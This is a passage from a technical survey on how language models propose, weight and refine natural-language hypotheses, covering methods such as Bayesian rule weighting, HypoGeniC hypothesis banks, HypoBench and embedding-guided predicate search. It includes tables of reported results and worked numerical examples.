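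Newer models are also much better at solving the grid puzzles themselves. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scored 26% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and the more recent Qwen3.5-27B scored 87%. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested how well seven models, including o3 and GPT-5.4, propose hypotheses to explain facts about invented worlds. The models found the right explanation with high accuracy when the world had a shallow hierarchy of categories and a single hypothesis was enough.

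### Wrong examples and invented words

A refinement loop that requires one rule to fit every example has trouble when one of the examples is wrong. In each List Functions task, which has eight examples, Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in some of the outputs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and search | No wrong examples | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
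| GPT-4, one rule, one round | 42 | 39 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, five rules, up to three rounds | 36 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude 2, five rules, up to three rounds | 36 | 13 | 8 | 4 |

A single wrong example lowered GPT-4's score only slightly when it wrote just one rule, but more than halved the scores of the two other models, which ran the full loop. Because the models differ, this doesn't prove that refinement caused the larger drop. Refinement may explain it, though, because the model is repeatedly told that its rule fails on the wrong example and prompted to write one that covers it. GPT-4 also did substantially worse with one wrong example when it ran the full loop. Warning it that some examples might be wrong helped, but did not restore its performance.

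People also had trouble with wrong examples. Crowd workers wrote rules for the same lists, and others compared their rules with GPT-4's. When one example was wrong and there was no warning, the share of GPT-4's rules judged to fit the examples at least as well as the human rule fell by 58%, and the corresponding share for people fell by 39%. With a warning, the share fell by 31% for GPT-4 and 34% for people, so the difference nearly disappeared.

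*Patterns Over Principles* (2025) proposes writing some rules from random subsets of the examples, since a subset may contain no errors. If one of eight examples is wrong, half of all subsets of four contain no errors. If two are wrong, about one in five do. The method also writes one rule from the full set, then refines the candidates using their failures.

To test unfamiliar symbols, Qiu and colleagues replaced the colour names in MiniSCAN with invented words, so that "dax" might mean "zup" instead of red, and kept the underlying grammar the same. With one rule and one round, GPT-4 solved 38% of the tasks instead of 46%, a difference that could be chance on 100 tasks. With the full loop, GPT-3.5 fell from 8% to 3% and Claude 2 from 13% to 9%. All three models did worse with the invented words, and Qiu and colleagues report that more rounds did not make up for the loss.

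When people describe these puzzles, they rely on what their readers already know. For one MiniARC puzzle, a crowd worker wrote "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it", which anyone who has played Tetris will understand. GPT-4 wrote a long list of conditions about which cells contain a 1 or a 4 and what their neighbours contain. Hints about common transformations made some of GPT-4's rules easier to read but didn't change the share of puzzles it solved.

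### Weighing several rules at once

A population of rules handles uncertainty more gracefully, because a misfit can lower a rule's weight without eliminating it. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, had a language model propose up to 100 rules in English and another call translate each into Python. The program removes duplicates and gives each remaining rule C the weight

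weight(C) ∝ Prior(C) × p(examples | C).

The predicted chance that a new item belongs to the concept is the total weight of the rules that include it. Christiano's objective multiplies the same two terms, but his search returns only the text with the highest product, while Ellis keeps all the rules.

His first test was the Number Game, a standard exercise in cognitive science. Someone sees a few numbers from a hidden set and judges which other numbers between 1 and 100 belong to it. If C contains |C| numbers, each example X has probability

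p(X | C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 if X is in C, and ε/100 if it isn't.

The small number ε allows for an occasional stray example. Dividing by |C| favours narrow rules. For example, four powers of two in a row would be unlikely if someone were drawing from all the even numbers.

This example uses ε = 0.1 and three rules with priors invented for illustration. The last two columns show the weights after one example (16) and after four (16, 8, 2 and 64).

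| Rule | Members | Prior | After one example | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.5 | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| Powers of two | 7 | 0.1 | 57.6% | 98.9% |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

For powers of two, each example has probability 0.9/7 + 0.001, or about 0.13. Multiplying the probabilities of the four examples gives 0.00028, and multiplying by the prior gives 0.000028. The same calculation for even numbers gives 0.000000065, which is more than 400 times smaller. The list of the four numbers fits best, about nine times better than powers of two, and scores lower only because its prior is tiny. A search that picked the rule with the highest likelihood would choose the list and predict that 32 doesn't belong.

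With these weights, the chance that 24 belongs falls from 42% to 0.2%. People still consider 24 somewhat plausible after the same four numbers, so Ellis adds a temperature T and raises each weight to the power 1/T before normalising. With T = 2, the even-numbers rule in this example would keep about 4% of the total weight.

### A prior learned from people

Ellis tried two priors. The first was the probability that CodeGen 350M, a small pretrained language model, gave to the rule's wording. For the second, a pretrained network turned each rule into 384 numbers, and gradient descent found the weighting of those numbers that best reproduced people's judgements. Fitting all of the roughly 400 parameters took between a few minutes and an hour on a laptop. The people only judged items and never had to write down a rule or say how plausible one was.

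The human data for the Number Game were the average ratings of eight people. With 50 to 100 proposals, the model's predictions matched ratings held out from the fitting fairly well with the pretrained prior and very closely with the learned prior. The match was much worse when the rules were in Python instead of English, even with a learned prior. It was also poor when the proposer wasn't given the examples. Replacing Codex with the open model LLaMA2 70B as the proposer made the match worse when there were few proposals, but with more proposals it was almost as good as with Codex.

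Ellis also compared his method with GPT-4 answering yes or no, with the sentence selection that Andreas and colleagues used, and with DreamCoder, a system that learns programs. DreamCoder trains a small neural network, with 64 hidden units, on about 100,000 number concepts in each training cycle. The network suggests programs rather than predicting which numbers belong, and the system tries about 10,000 programs per task. DreamCoder's predictions matched people's ratings less well than those of Ellis's method with 100 sentences.

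That result is weak evidence about accuracy, because the Number Game has no right answers. Ellis also fitted his prior directly to human ratings, while DreamCoder tuned its prior to make the example sets probable. He lists this as one possible reason for the difference, along with the choice of English.

The questions in his second experiment do have right answers. A learner sees a batch of one to five shapes, guesses which ones are "wudsy", is told the answer, and then sees the next batch. The data covered 112 concepts, such as the largest blue shape, and 1,596 people. With 100 new proposals per batch from GPT-4, the model explained 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. GPT-4 alone did worse on both. A search over logical formulas, using 28 building blocks chosen for this dataset, matched people slightly less well than the model did, even after about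 a billion proposals.

Fitting the prior was critical here, which complicates the claim about learning from few examples. Ellis trained and tested on the same 112 concepts, though with different example sequences and people, so the prior could learn which kinds of concept the experiment used. He also tested two other concepts, shapes of the most common colour and shapes of the least common colour, on 16 new people. The model learned the first after two batches and the second after four, where people needed three. The formula search couldn't express either concept.

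### Revising the population after each observation

In both of these experiments, the proposer writes new rules from the examples instead of revising old ones. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, combined weighting with refinement. Their method adapts sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that tracks a changing probability distribution with a small set of samples, called particles. Here each particle is a sentence. After each new observation:

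1. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit the data worst. Rules that already fit well stay as they are.
2. The program draws rules evenly from the old population and the rewrites, and weights each one.
3. It resamples in proportion to the weights, so strong rules multiply and weak ones disappear.

In one run, the rule "there must be a blue block" held until a scene with a blue block touching a green one turned out negative. GPT-4 Turbo then changed the rule to "there must be a blue block touching a red block".

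The general weight formula divides by the probability that the proposer would write the rule, and includes a term for moving back from the new rule to an old one. In this version both are the same for every rule in the pool, so they cancel, leaving prior times likelihood as in Ellis's method. Piriyakulkij and colleagues prove that their weights are correct on average, but the proof assumes that every rule with nonzero posterior probability can be selected. A rule that GPT-4 Turbo never suggests cannot be selected.

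Zhang and colleagues use a similar cycle in the weighted version of their method, but call their weighting a pragmatic scheme rather than a formal sequential Monte Carlo sampler. They keep the weights nearly equal early in training to encourage exploration, and let them differ more later.

The main test was based on Zendo, a game in which the player works out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks, such as "a blue and a red touch". The player sees one arrangement that obeys the rule, builds seven more and learns whether each obeys it, then judges eight new ones. Random guessing gets four right on average. In ActiveACRE, the player tries seven combinations of eight objects on a Blicket machine and then predicts the result for every combination.

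Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested hard and fuzzy rules. A single contrary observation eliminates a hard rule but only reduces the weight of a fuzzy rule, because a fuzzy rule can be wrong some of the time.

| Method | Zendo, correct out of 8 | ActiveACRE, tasks solved out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model plays directly | 4.60 | 0 |
| People | 5.26 | not tested |
| Revised population, fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 3 |
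| New hard rules each time | 6.01 | 2 |
| Refinement, hard rules | 6.18 | 3 |
| Revised population, hard rules | 6.55 | 7 |

The refinement row follows the approach of Qiu and colleagues, so this directly compares refining the best rule with revising a population of rules. Revising a population did better both times, but not by much. On Zendo the lead is about two standard errors, and seven tasks against three could easily be chance. The lead on Zendo also depended on the budget. With one proposer call per observation instead of five, both methods scored 6.15. With ten calls, the population scored 6.38 and refinement 5.83.

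The number of solved tasks is the most informative measure for ActiveACRE. If three of the eight objects are Blickets, seven-eighths of all combinations set off the machine, so a player who always predicts a sound will be right 87.5% of the time without learning anything.

None of these baselines is a network trained on the tasks. The other comparison was with an earlier model of human play that searches for rules written in a formal language. That language can't express the rule "the majority of blocks is red", which 20 new participants and the language-model method each learned 30% to 40% of the time.

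The most accurate version was the least like people. Across the ten Zendo rules, the version with fuzzy rules explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy on arrangements that did and didn't obey a rule. The version with hard rules explained 10%, and fuzzy rules without revision of the population explained only 5%, so both fuzzy rules and revision were necessary for the closer match. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that people look for rules that mostly hold because few regularities in everyday life are exact. They did not fit the model to the Zendo data numerically, but they reported that certain noise settings and prompts made its behaviour more human-like, so the 57% may somewhat overstate how closely the model matches people.

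### Choosing the next experiment

The program can also use the weighted population to choose experiments. Piriyakulkij and colleagues pick the arrangement with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose result should change the weights most. With hard rules, this is an arrangement for which rules holding half the total weight predict a positive result and the rest predict a negative one. Testing it provides one bit of information. A 90–10 split provides about 0.47 bits, and an arrangement on which all the rules agree provides none. Seven even splits can distinguish at most 128 equally likely rules.

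GPT-4 Turbo suggested good rules but poor experiments. On Zendo, the hard-rule version scored 4.72 out of 8 when the language model was given the current rules and chose each arrangement itself. That version scored 5.84 with arrangements from a random generator the researchers had written for the game, and 6.55 when the language model suggested ten arrangements and the program chose the one with the highest expected gain.

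Most of that improvement came from the choosing. The table shows scores when the program picks from different numbers of suggestions.

| Source of suggestions | 1 suggestion | 5 suggestions | 10 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generator | 5.84 | 6.23 | 6.55 |
| Language model | 5.73 | 6.19 | 6.55 |

With a single suggestion, the program has nothing to choose between, yet the language model scored a full point higher than the 4.72 it got when it chose for itself. In the first test, the model only had to name a good experiment, whereas in the second it had to suggest arrangements that would support or refute each rule. The wording of the first prompt may therefore explain much of the model's poor result compared with chance, but even with the better prompt it did no better than the random generator.

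## Banks of hypotheses for predicting labels

In Zendo or the Number Game, a single rule decides every case, so a learner can hope to find one hypothesis that explains all the data. No single hypothesis can do this for a task like detecting fake hotel reviews. Fake reviews tend to use more superlatives and genuine ones more often mention the reason for the trip, but each clue helps with only some reviews. In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore keep a bank of up to 20 hypotheses and predict labels from the whole bank.

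Their method, HypoGeniC, scores hypotheses using an approach from the multi-armed bandit problem, whereas Ellis weighted them by prior and likelihood. In the bandit problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each hypothesis is a machine, and testing it on a training example is a pull.

### Building the bank

1. The proposer reads ten labelled examples and writes the first hypotheses.
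2. The program goes through the training examples one at a time. For each, it takes the hypotheses with the highest rewards (two from a bank of three, or ten from a bank of 20), and the interpreter predicts the label with each one separately.
3. The program updates the rewards of the hypotheses it has just tested.
4. If enough of them got the example wrong, the program puts the example in a store of errors. The threshold rises during training, so new hypotheses come often at first and rarely later.
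5. When the store holds ten examples, the proposer writes new hypotheses from those ten. The program empties the store and keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards.

HypoGeniC generates new hypotheses for the cases that its current ones get wrong, so a hypothesis that works for half the reviews can stay unchanged. Qiu and colleagues' loop instead rewrites its best rule.

The reward of a hypothesis is

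reward = (share of its tests that it got right) + α √(log t / n),

where n is the number of examples it has been tested on, t is the number of training examples processed so far, and α is 0.5. The second term is an exploration bonus, which favours hypotheses with few tests.

For example, suppose that after 50 training examples, hypothesis A has correctly predicted 14 of 20 labels and hypothesis B has correctly predicted 6 of 10. With natural logarithms, A's reward is 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92 and B's is 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91. A therefore gets the last place among the hypotheses tested on example 51, and its prediction is wrong. Its accuracy falls to 14 out of 21, its bonus barely changes, and its reward drops to 0.88. B's reward is still 0.91, so B takes A's place on the next example, even though it is less accurate so far.

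The bonus is large for such small datasets. After 200 examples, a hypothesis that got 11 of 20 right has a reward of 0.81, while one that got 140 of 200 right has 0.78. A new hypothesis that is barely better than a coin toss can therefore rank above one with a longer and better record. HypoGeniC ignores the bonus when predicting and uses training accuracy instead.

With a bank of 20 hypotheses, the search makes up to ten interpreter calls per example, or about 2,000 for 200 examples. An average experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo cost $2.05 and took an hour and a half.

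### Predicting from the bank

Zhou and colleagues tried four ways to label a new case:

- The interpreter applies only the hypothesis with the highest training accuracy.
- The interpreter picks out the hypotheses that are relevant to the case and predicts with each. The program adds up the votes, weighted by training accuracy.
- The interpreter sees several hypotheses, each with training examples it got right. It chooses the hypothesis whose examples look most like the new case and applies it, all in one prompt.
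- The interpreter does the same in two prompts, one for choosing and one for applying.

On hotel reviews, choosing and applying hypotheses in one prompt worked best, since most hypotheses described only genuine reviews or only fake ones. The choice of method mattered less on the other tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often at least one hypothesis in the bank gave the right answer. On three real datasets, the averages were between 84% and 89%, which they take as a sign that the hypotheses are good. This is weak evidence because the labels have only two values, so at least one of three independent coin tosses would be right 87.5% of the time.

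### Two hundred examples

The first of the four tasks is artificial. The learner has to predict which of six colours of shoes a customer will buy, and the customer always matches their shirt. The second is to tell 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from 800 fake ones, which people do about as well as chance. The third asks which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, and the fourth asks which of two tweets by the same person on the same topic got more retweets.

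For each task, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 training examples and 300 test examples. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 and on 1,000 examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training examples | Shoes | Reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 200 | 100 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 | 100 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
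| Llama-2-7B | 200 | 100 | 88.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 100 | 92.3 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| HypoGeniC, Claude 2.1 | Up to 200 | 100 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| HypoGeniC, Mixtral | Up to 200 | 98 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| HypoGeniC, GPT-3.5-turbo | Up to 200 | 100 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |

On the shoe task, every method found the correct rule, and Mixtral lost two points only because it sometimes ignored the rule and picked a random colour for the sake of "variety". On the review task, both networks beat every bank by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues suspect that individual word choices reveal fake reviews, and that fine-tuned networks learn this pattern more easily than language models can state it as a rule.

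On headlines and tweets, the banks beat the networks trained on 200 examples by 10 to 15 points, but those networks were only about 50% accurate on questions with two possible answers, which is about what guessing would give. With just three examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 60% on headlines and 62% on tweets, about as well as it did with its bank. Most of the banks' advantage over the networks on these two tasks therefore seems to come from what the language models had already learned about popular writing.

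With 1,000 examples, RoBERTa reached 60% on headlines and 62% on tweets. The best bank was still ahead by 3.7 and 0.7 points, but the margin of error on each accuracy is about 5.5 points.

The banks' figures are also inflated, because each is the best result across two bank sizes, five training-set sizes and four ways of predicting, or up to 40 combinations. If all 40 had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best would score about six points above its true accuracy. The real runs share test examples, so the inflation is smaller. When Zhou and colleagues used all 200 examples and only the most accurate hypothesis, the three models scored between 57.7% and 58.7% on headlines and between 56.3% and 62.0% on tweets. Compared with those scores, RoBERTa with 1,000 examples is slightly ahead on headlines and level with the best bank on tweets.

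Five times as many examples were enough to erase the banks' lead. The full datasets contain 13,174 pairs of tweets and 22,666 headline tests, but the networks were trained on at most 1,000 of either. More examples didn't reliably help the banks, whose accuracy on the real tasks sometimes peaked at 25 or 100 examples.

The cycle of errors and new hypotheses helped, though less than the averages suggest. It added an average of 8.1 points on headlines and 7 on tweets compared with using the best of the initial hypotheses. Much of that gain came from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose context window was too small to fit the training examples in the initial step. For Claude and Mixtral, the average gain was 2.3 points on headlines and 2.5 on tweets. On reviews, all three models gained between 4.7 and 7.7 points.

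### New cities and other interpreters

A rule written in words might carry over to new data better than a network's weights, as Barnes hoped it would for huskies on grass. Zhou and colleagues tested this with reviews from four cities and different websites.

| Method | Training examples | Chicago reviews | New reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 200 | 84.0 | 73.0 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 | 91.0 | 79.7 |
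| Llama-2-7B | 200 | 88.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 92.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude 2.1, weighted vote | Up to 200 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude 2.1, best hypothesis | Up to 200 | 67.3 | 71.7 |

In the new cities, the networks trained on 200 reviews lost 10 or 11 points of accuracy, while Claude's bank did slightly better than before. Its weighted vote was 1.7 points above RoBERTa, which is well within the margin of error, and four points below Llama. With 1,000 examples, both networks were ahead of the bank, and Llama lost only 3.6 points. The rules transferred well, but their accuracy was lower to begin with.

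Putting training examples in the prompt made transfer worse. The single-prompt method, which worked best on the Chicago reviews, lost between 1.7 and 8.3 points on the new reviews. The two-prompt method, which leaves the Chicago examples out when it applies the hypothesis, gained about three or four points.

Other models could also apply the hypotheses, sometimes better than the model that wrote them. GPT-3.5-turbo's best hypothesis for fake reviews scored 57.3% when the same model applied it and 75.3% when Claude did. Zhou and colleagues see some conflict between these results and Qiu and colleagues' finding that language models apply rules unreliably. They suggest the results differ because their own tasks need only ordinary language, while Qiu and colleagues' tasks needed symbolic steps.

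Readable rules can show how a clue works as well as which label it suggests. Earlier researchers had found that the word "future" is a sign of a fake review, but one of the hypotheses linked future travel plans to genuine reviews. Both could be true, since someone may write "future" without describing travel plans, as in a complaint about never staying at the hotel again. An interpreter reading the sentence can distinguish these uses, which a word count treats as the same.

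### Scoring criteria from thirty ratings

A bank can also predict a number. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) uses one to imitate people's ratings of summaries and stories. Each hypothesis is a guide to scoring one aspect of a quality such as coherence. One might describe how to score the logical order of events from 1 to 5.

They build on *HypoRefine*, a version of HypoGeniC that also gives the proposer findings from research papers (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Literature Meets Data*). The reward now falls with the square of the gap between the human rating and the interpreter's score, and an example counts as an error when the gap exceeds a threshold. Finally, the program keeps the five guides whose scores correlate best with the human ratings, and rates a new text by averaging their scores.

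HypoEval uses 30 human ratings for each quality. Li, Li and Tan compared it with Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the same number of ratings and, separately, on 200 (100 for one of the four datasets). The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when a method ranks texts exactly as people do and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. SummEval and NewsRoom are collections of rated summaries, and G-Eval is a prompting method that uses no ratings.

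| Method | Ratings used | SummEval, coherence | SummEval, fluency | SummEval, relevance | NewsRoom, informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| HypoEval, Llama-3.3-70B | 30 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

HypoEval beat the network on all four when each had 30 ratings, but the network did better on two when each had 200. Averaged over the eight qualities in the two summary datasets, the network with 200 ratings had a correlation of 0.57, and HypoEval with Llama-3.3-70B had 0.56. Li, Li and Tan report that HypoEval was ahead by 11.95% on average across their experiments, which also include stories.

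The network has 8 billion parameters and HypoEval's interpreter has 70 billion, so the comparison partly reflects model size. G-Eval's row shows how well the larger model did without human ratings. On one of the story datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored texts directly, also without ratings, and on four of six qualities it agreed with people better than the network trained on 200 ratings. Fine-tuning a model the same size as the interpreter would have better tested what the written guides add.

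### Recovering known rules

Nobody knows the true rules behind real data, so accuracy on it can't show whether a bank of hypotheses contains all of them. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes seven real tasks, but most of its 194 datasets are artificial and built from known rules.

On the real tasks, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the training part of datasets with 700 to 1,600 examples each. They tested every method on data from other sources, such as different websites or communities. The figures are average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of two to four points.

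| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | 65.7 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 66.9 |
| Hypotheses from one round | 66.1 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 61.6 |
| Refinement, as in Qiu and colleagues | 66.0 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 63.6 |
| HypoGeniC | 71.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| HypoGeniC with research papers | 75.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 74.9 |

The fine-tuned network scored 77.3% on the same data, tying with the best bank. On new examples from the original sources, the network scored 84.7% and the best bank scored 8.7 points lower. The hotel review results followed the same pattern, with an older network and fewer tasks. The network learns more about the data it trains on, but much of what it learns beyond the bank doesn't carry over to data from other sources.

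The methods that learn from data don't always beat a few examples in the prompt, although Liu, Huang and colleagues say they all do. With Llama-3.1-70B, one round of hypotheses did worse than the examples, as did refinement, and HypoGeniC did about the same. Scores also depended on which model applied the hypotheses. Qwen's hypotheses scored 78.0% when Qwen applied them and 64.7% when GPT-4o-mini did.

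For the artificial tasks, they measure how much of the truth a bank contains:

discovery rate = (share of true features found) × (average correctness of the stated relationships for those features).

Suppose admission to a college depends on three features, and the bank names two of them. If it describes one feature's effect correctly (scored 1) and the other's partly correctly (scored 0.5), the average score is 3/4. The rate is the share of features named times that average, 2/3 × 3/4, or 50%. Adding wrong hypotheses to the bank doesn't lower the rate. GPT-4o makes the ratings, and it agreed substantially with two human judges on a sample of 100.

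In the easiest datasets, one feature decides the outcome and there are no wrong labels or irrelevant features. On these, HypoGeniC recovered 93.8% of the true rule with DeepSeek and 75.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Requiring two features together, such as an A in maths and a publication, did little to lower recovery, which even rose with Qwen and Llama. When the outcome depended on a decision tree three or four tests deep, recovery fell sharply for every model, to 38.8% at best. A tree with four levels can separate 16 kinds of applicant, so a hypothesis about one feature covers only part of the rule, and HypoGeniC tests each hypothesis on its own.

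Other complications lowered recovery just as much. DeepSeek's recovery fell to 40.0% when more of the labels were wrong and to 38.3% when the data included more irrelevant features. All four models also did worse when the text hinted at a feature instead of stating it.

The proposer's expectations strongly influenced the results. On the college and shoe tasks, the models recovered more than half of the easy rules without seeing any data. On the voting and personality tasks, they recovered less than 20% without data, and the best models with data reached only 66.7% and 48.3%, respectively.

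Liu, Huang and colleagues then reversed the college admission rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. Three of the four models still found the reversed rules when they were simple, but average recovery fell below 15% when they were more complex. A prior that favours sensible explanations helps the labeller reject the snow rule for huskies, but it slows the search when the true rule is strange.

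They didn't fine-tune a network on the artificial datasets, so it is unclear whether one would have learned the deeper trees from the same examples.

### Opposite winners on Shoes and Zendo

HypoGeniC beat refinement for every model in HypoBench. However, in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) found that the better method can depend on the task. They used two artificial tasks with 80 training and 20 test examples, and repeated each experiment on three generated datasets. One in ten training labels was wrong.

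In Shoes, a pair suits business if it is black, leather, formal and expensive, or if it is synthetic leather, casual and very comfortable. The Zendo rules can depend on where the pieces are or which of them touch.

| Method and model | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, GPT-4o | 96.7 | 50.0 |
| Refinement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| Refinement, DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0 | 46.7 |
| HypoGeniC, GPT-4o | 51.7 | 73.3 |
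| HypoGeniC, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| HypoGeniC, DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Logic solver, GPT-4o | 87.9 | 76.7 |
| Logic solver, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 81.3 |

Refinement received each example as a structured record and produced Python programs, while HypoGeniC received a prose description and produced English hypotheses. On Shoes, the record lists colour, material and price, and a program can check several conditions exactly and join two rules with "or". A bank of separate sentences has trouble doing this, because each sentence has to do well on its own and a language model has to apply it.

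On Zendo, the program has to search for pieces with the right relation to each other, and refinement usually produced programs that checked for the wrong one. With GPT-4o, its F1 score, which is lower when a program neglects either class, was 34.1%. A program that gave the same answer to every example would score about 33%, so these programs barely distinguished the two classes. HypoGeniC didn't necessarily find the right rule either. In one example, its hypothesis that there must be at least two green pieces was wrong and scored 55%. But a hypothesis only loosely related to the rule can still beat chance, and an interpreter that reads English can apply it flexibly.

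The results therefore reflect the difference between code and prose as much as the difference between the two ways of searching. Each baseline figure comes from only 60 test examples, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the reversal is much larger than that.

The third method comes from inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. Normally an expert has to supply the vocabulary, such as "is leather" or "touches". Yang and colleagues have language models invent the vocabulary and translate each description into facts. A solver then looks for the set of rules with the lowest total of length, false positives and false negatives. Because the solver chooses the rules together, different rules can cover different cases. HypoGeniC can't do this because it tests hypotheses one at a time. Yang and colleagues' method did worse than refinement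 on Shoes but was the only one to do well on both tasks. They compared it only with other language-model methods, not with a trained network.

### Tests written in code

A bank that ranks sentences by accuracy will also keep sentences that rely on spurious correlations. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier methods found that "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. The phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, so its association with Republicans reverses in other sessions. The hypothesis looked accurate because the data covered the two parties' periods in the majority unevenly.

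ExperiGen uses one language-model agent to propose a hypothesis and another to test it by writing and running code. To test the hypothesis that longer arguments are more persuasive, for example, the testing agent measures length, runs a statistical test and reports the size of the effect. Longer arguments also tend to cite more sources, so the next test can hold citations constant and check whether length still matters. The proposing agent uses each result to revise the hypothesis. If a hypothesis passes, the program adds it to a bank that guides later proposals.

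Testing many versions of one idea makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so ExperiGen divides the significance threshold by the number of revisions. With five revisions and a threshold of 0.05, each version needs a p-value of 0.01 or lower. This corrects only for revisions of a single starting idea, so if 100 starting ideas were all false, up to five could still be expected to pass.

Across ten tasks, some from an existing benchmark, ExperiGen's hypotheses predicted outcomes better on average than those of other methods. The other methods included HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs, which uses a network's internal features to guide the search. Sengupta and colleagues give the lead as both 7–17% and 7–17 percentage points, so its size is unclear. From a starting accuracy of 70%, a 7% improvement is about five points. In a manual check, data scientists judged fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's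 discoveries to be false, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods.

Benchmarks are starting to test for causes too. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) builds artificial worlds with hidden causal mechanisms. In some of these worlds, a trend reverses when the data are split into groups. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks with real data, such as HypoBench, generally lack a fully specified mechanism to check answers against.

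An experiment with random assignment can rule out causes that nobody recorded, which holding citations constant can't do. Sengupta and colleagues ran one with a large consumer brand, using hypotheses about what makes people fill in a sign-up form. They report an effect of +344%, with a probability below one in a million that chance alone would produce a difference that large.

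## Letting a continuous model guide the search for words

HypoGeniC, refinement and ExperiGen all start with a language model's guesses, then test them on the data. A test can show that a guess is poor, but it can't show which similar wording would do better, because text has no gradient. Hybrid methods avoid this problem by first using gradient descent to fit a vector to the data. A language model then reads the texts that match the vector and describes what they have in common.

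### Predicates as features

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, build statistical models in which some of the parameters are sentences. Each predicate acts as a feature, with the value 1 if it is true of a text and 0 if it isn't. The interpreter, Flan-T5, decides which. If φ(x) is the list of these values for text x, and w is a list of weights, one for each predicate, then the probability of drawing x from the collection is

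p(x) ∝ exp(w · φ(x)).

In their example, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. Suppose the collection has four texts, one for each combination of the two features. The weights add up to 3 for the non-English sports text, 0 for the non-English text on another subject, −2 for the English sports text and −5 for the English text on another subject. Exponentiating and normalising these sums gives the non-English sports text a probability of about 95%.

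Several kinds of model can use the same features. In the clustering model, each text belongs to one cluster, and all texts that fit the cluster's predicate are equally likely. In the time-series model, the weights change gradually, so a predicate can become more or less common over time. The classification model uses the features to predict a label by logistic regression, with separate weights for each class.

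Finding good weights for fixed predicates is easy. To find good predicates, Zhong and colleagues temporarily replace each one with a direction in embedding space, a step called continuous relaxation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program replaces the predicate's true-or-false value for x with the dot product of the direction and the embedding of x, which is high when the two point the same way. Since the dot product changes smoothly as the direction turns, gradient descent can adjust the direction to fit the data.

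The program then converts the direction back into words. GPT-3.5-turbo receives a sample of texts sorted by their dot products and suggests predicates that are more often true near the top of the list. The interpreter checks whether each predicate is true of each text, and the program keeps the five predicates whose results correlate best with the dot products.

### One iteration on twelve texts

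Suppose a collection has four texts about football, four about elections and four about cooking, and the program is looking for three clusters. It currently has these predicates:

| Predicate | True of | Rise in loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| "is about sport" | 4 football texts | 3.0 |
| "is about politics" | 4 election texts | 2.3 |
| "mentions a person" | 2 football, 3 election and 1 cooking text | 0.7 |

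The loss is the sum of −log p(x) over the texts. If a cluster's predicate is true of n texts, each text in that cluster adds log n, so the program puts each text in the narrowest cluster that fits. Texts that fit no predicate go into a background cluster, which covers all twelve texts, and add log 12 each. Three of the cooking texts are in the background cluster, and the total loss is 20.3.

1. The program drops "mentions a person", because the loss rises least without it.
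2. It picks a random text and uses its embedding as the starting direction for a new cluster. It then alternates ten times between assigning texts to clusters and adjusting the direction. The other two predicates stay fixed and already cover football and elections, so the largest reduction in loss comes from turning the direction towards the cooking texts.
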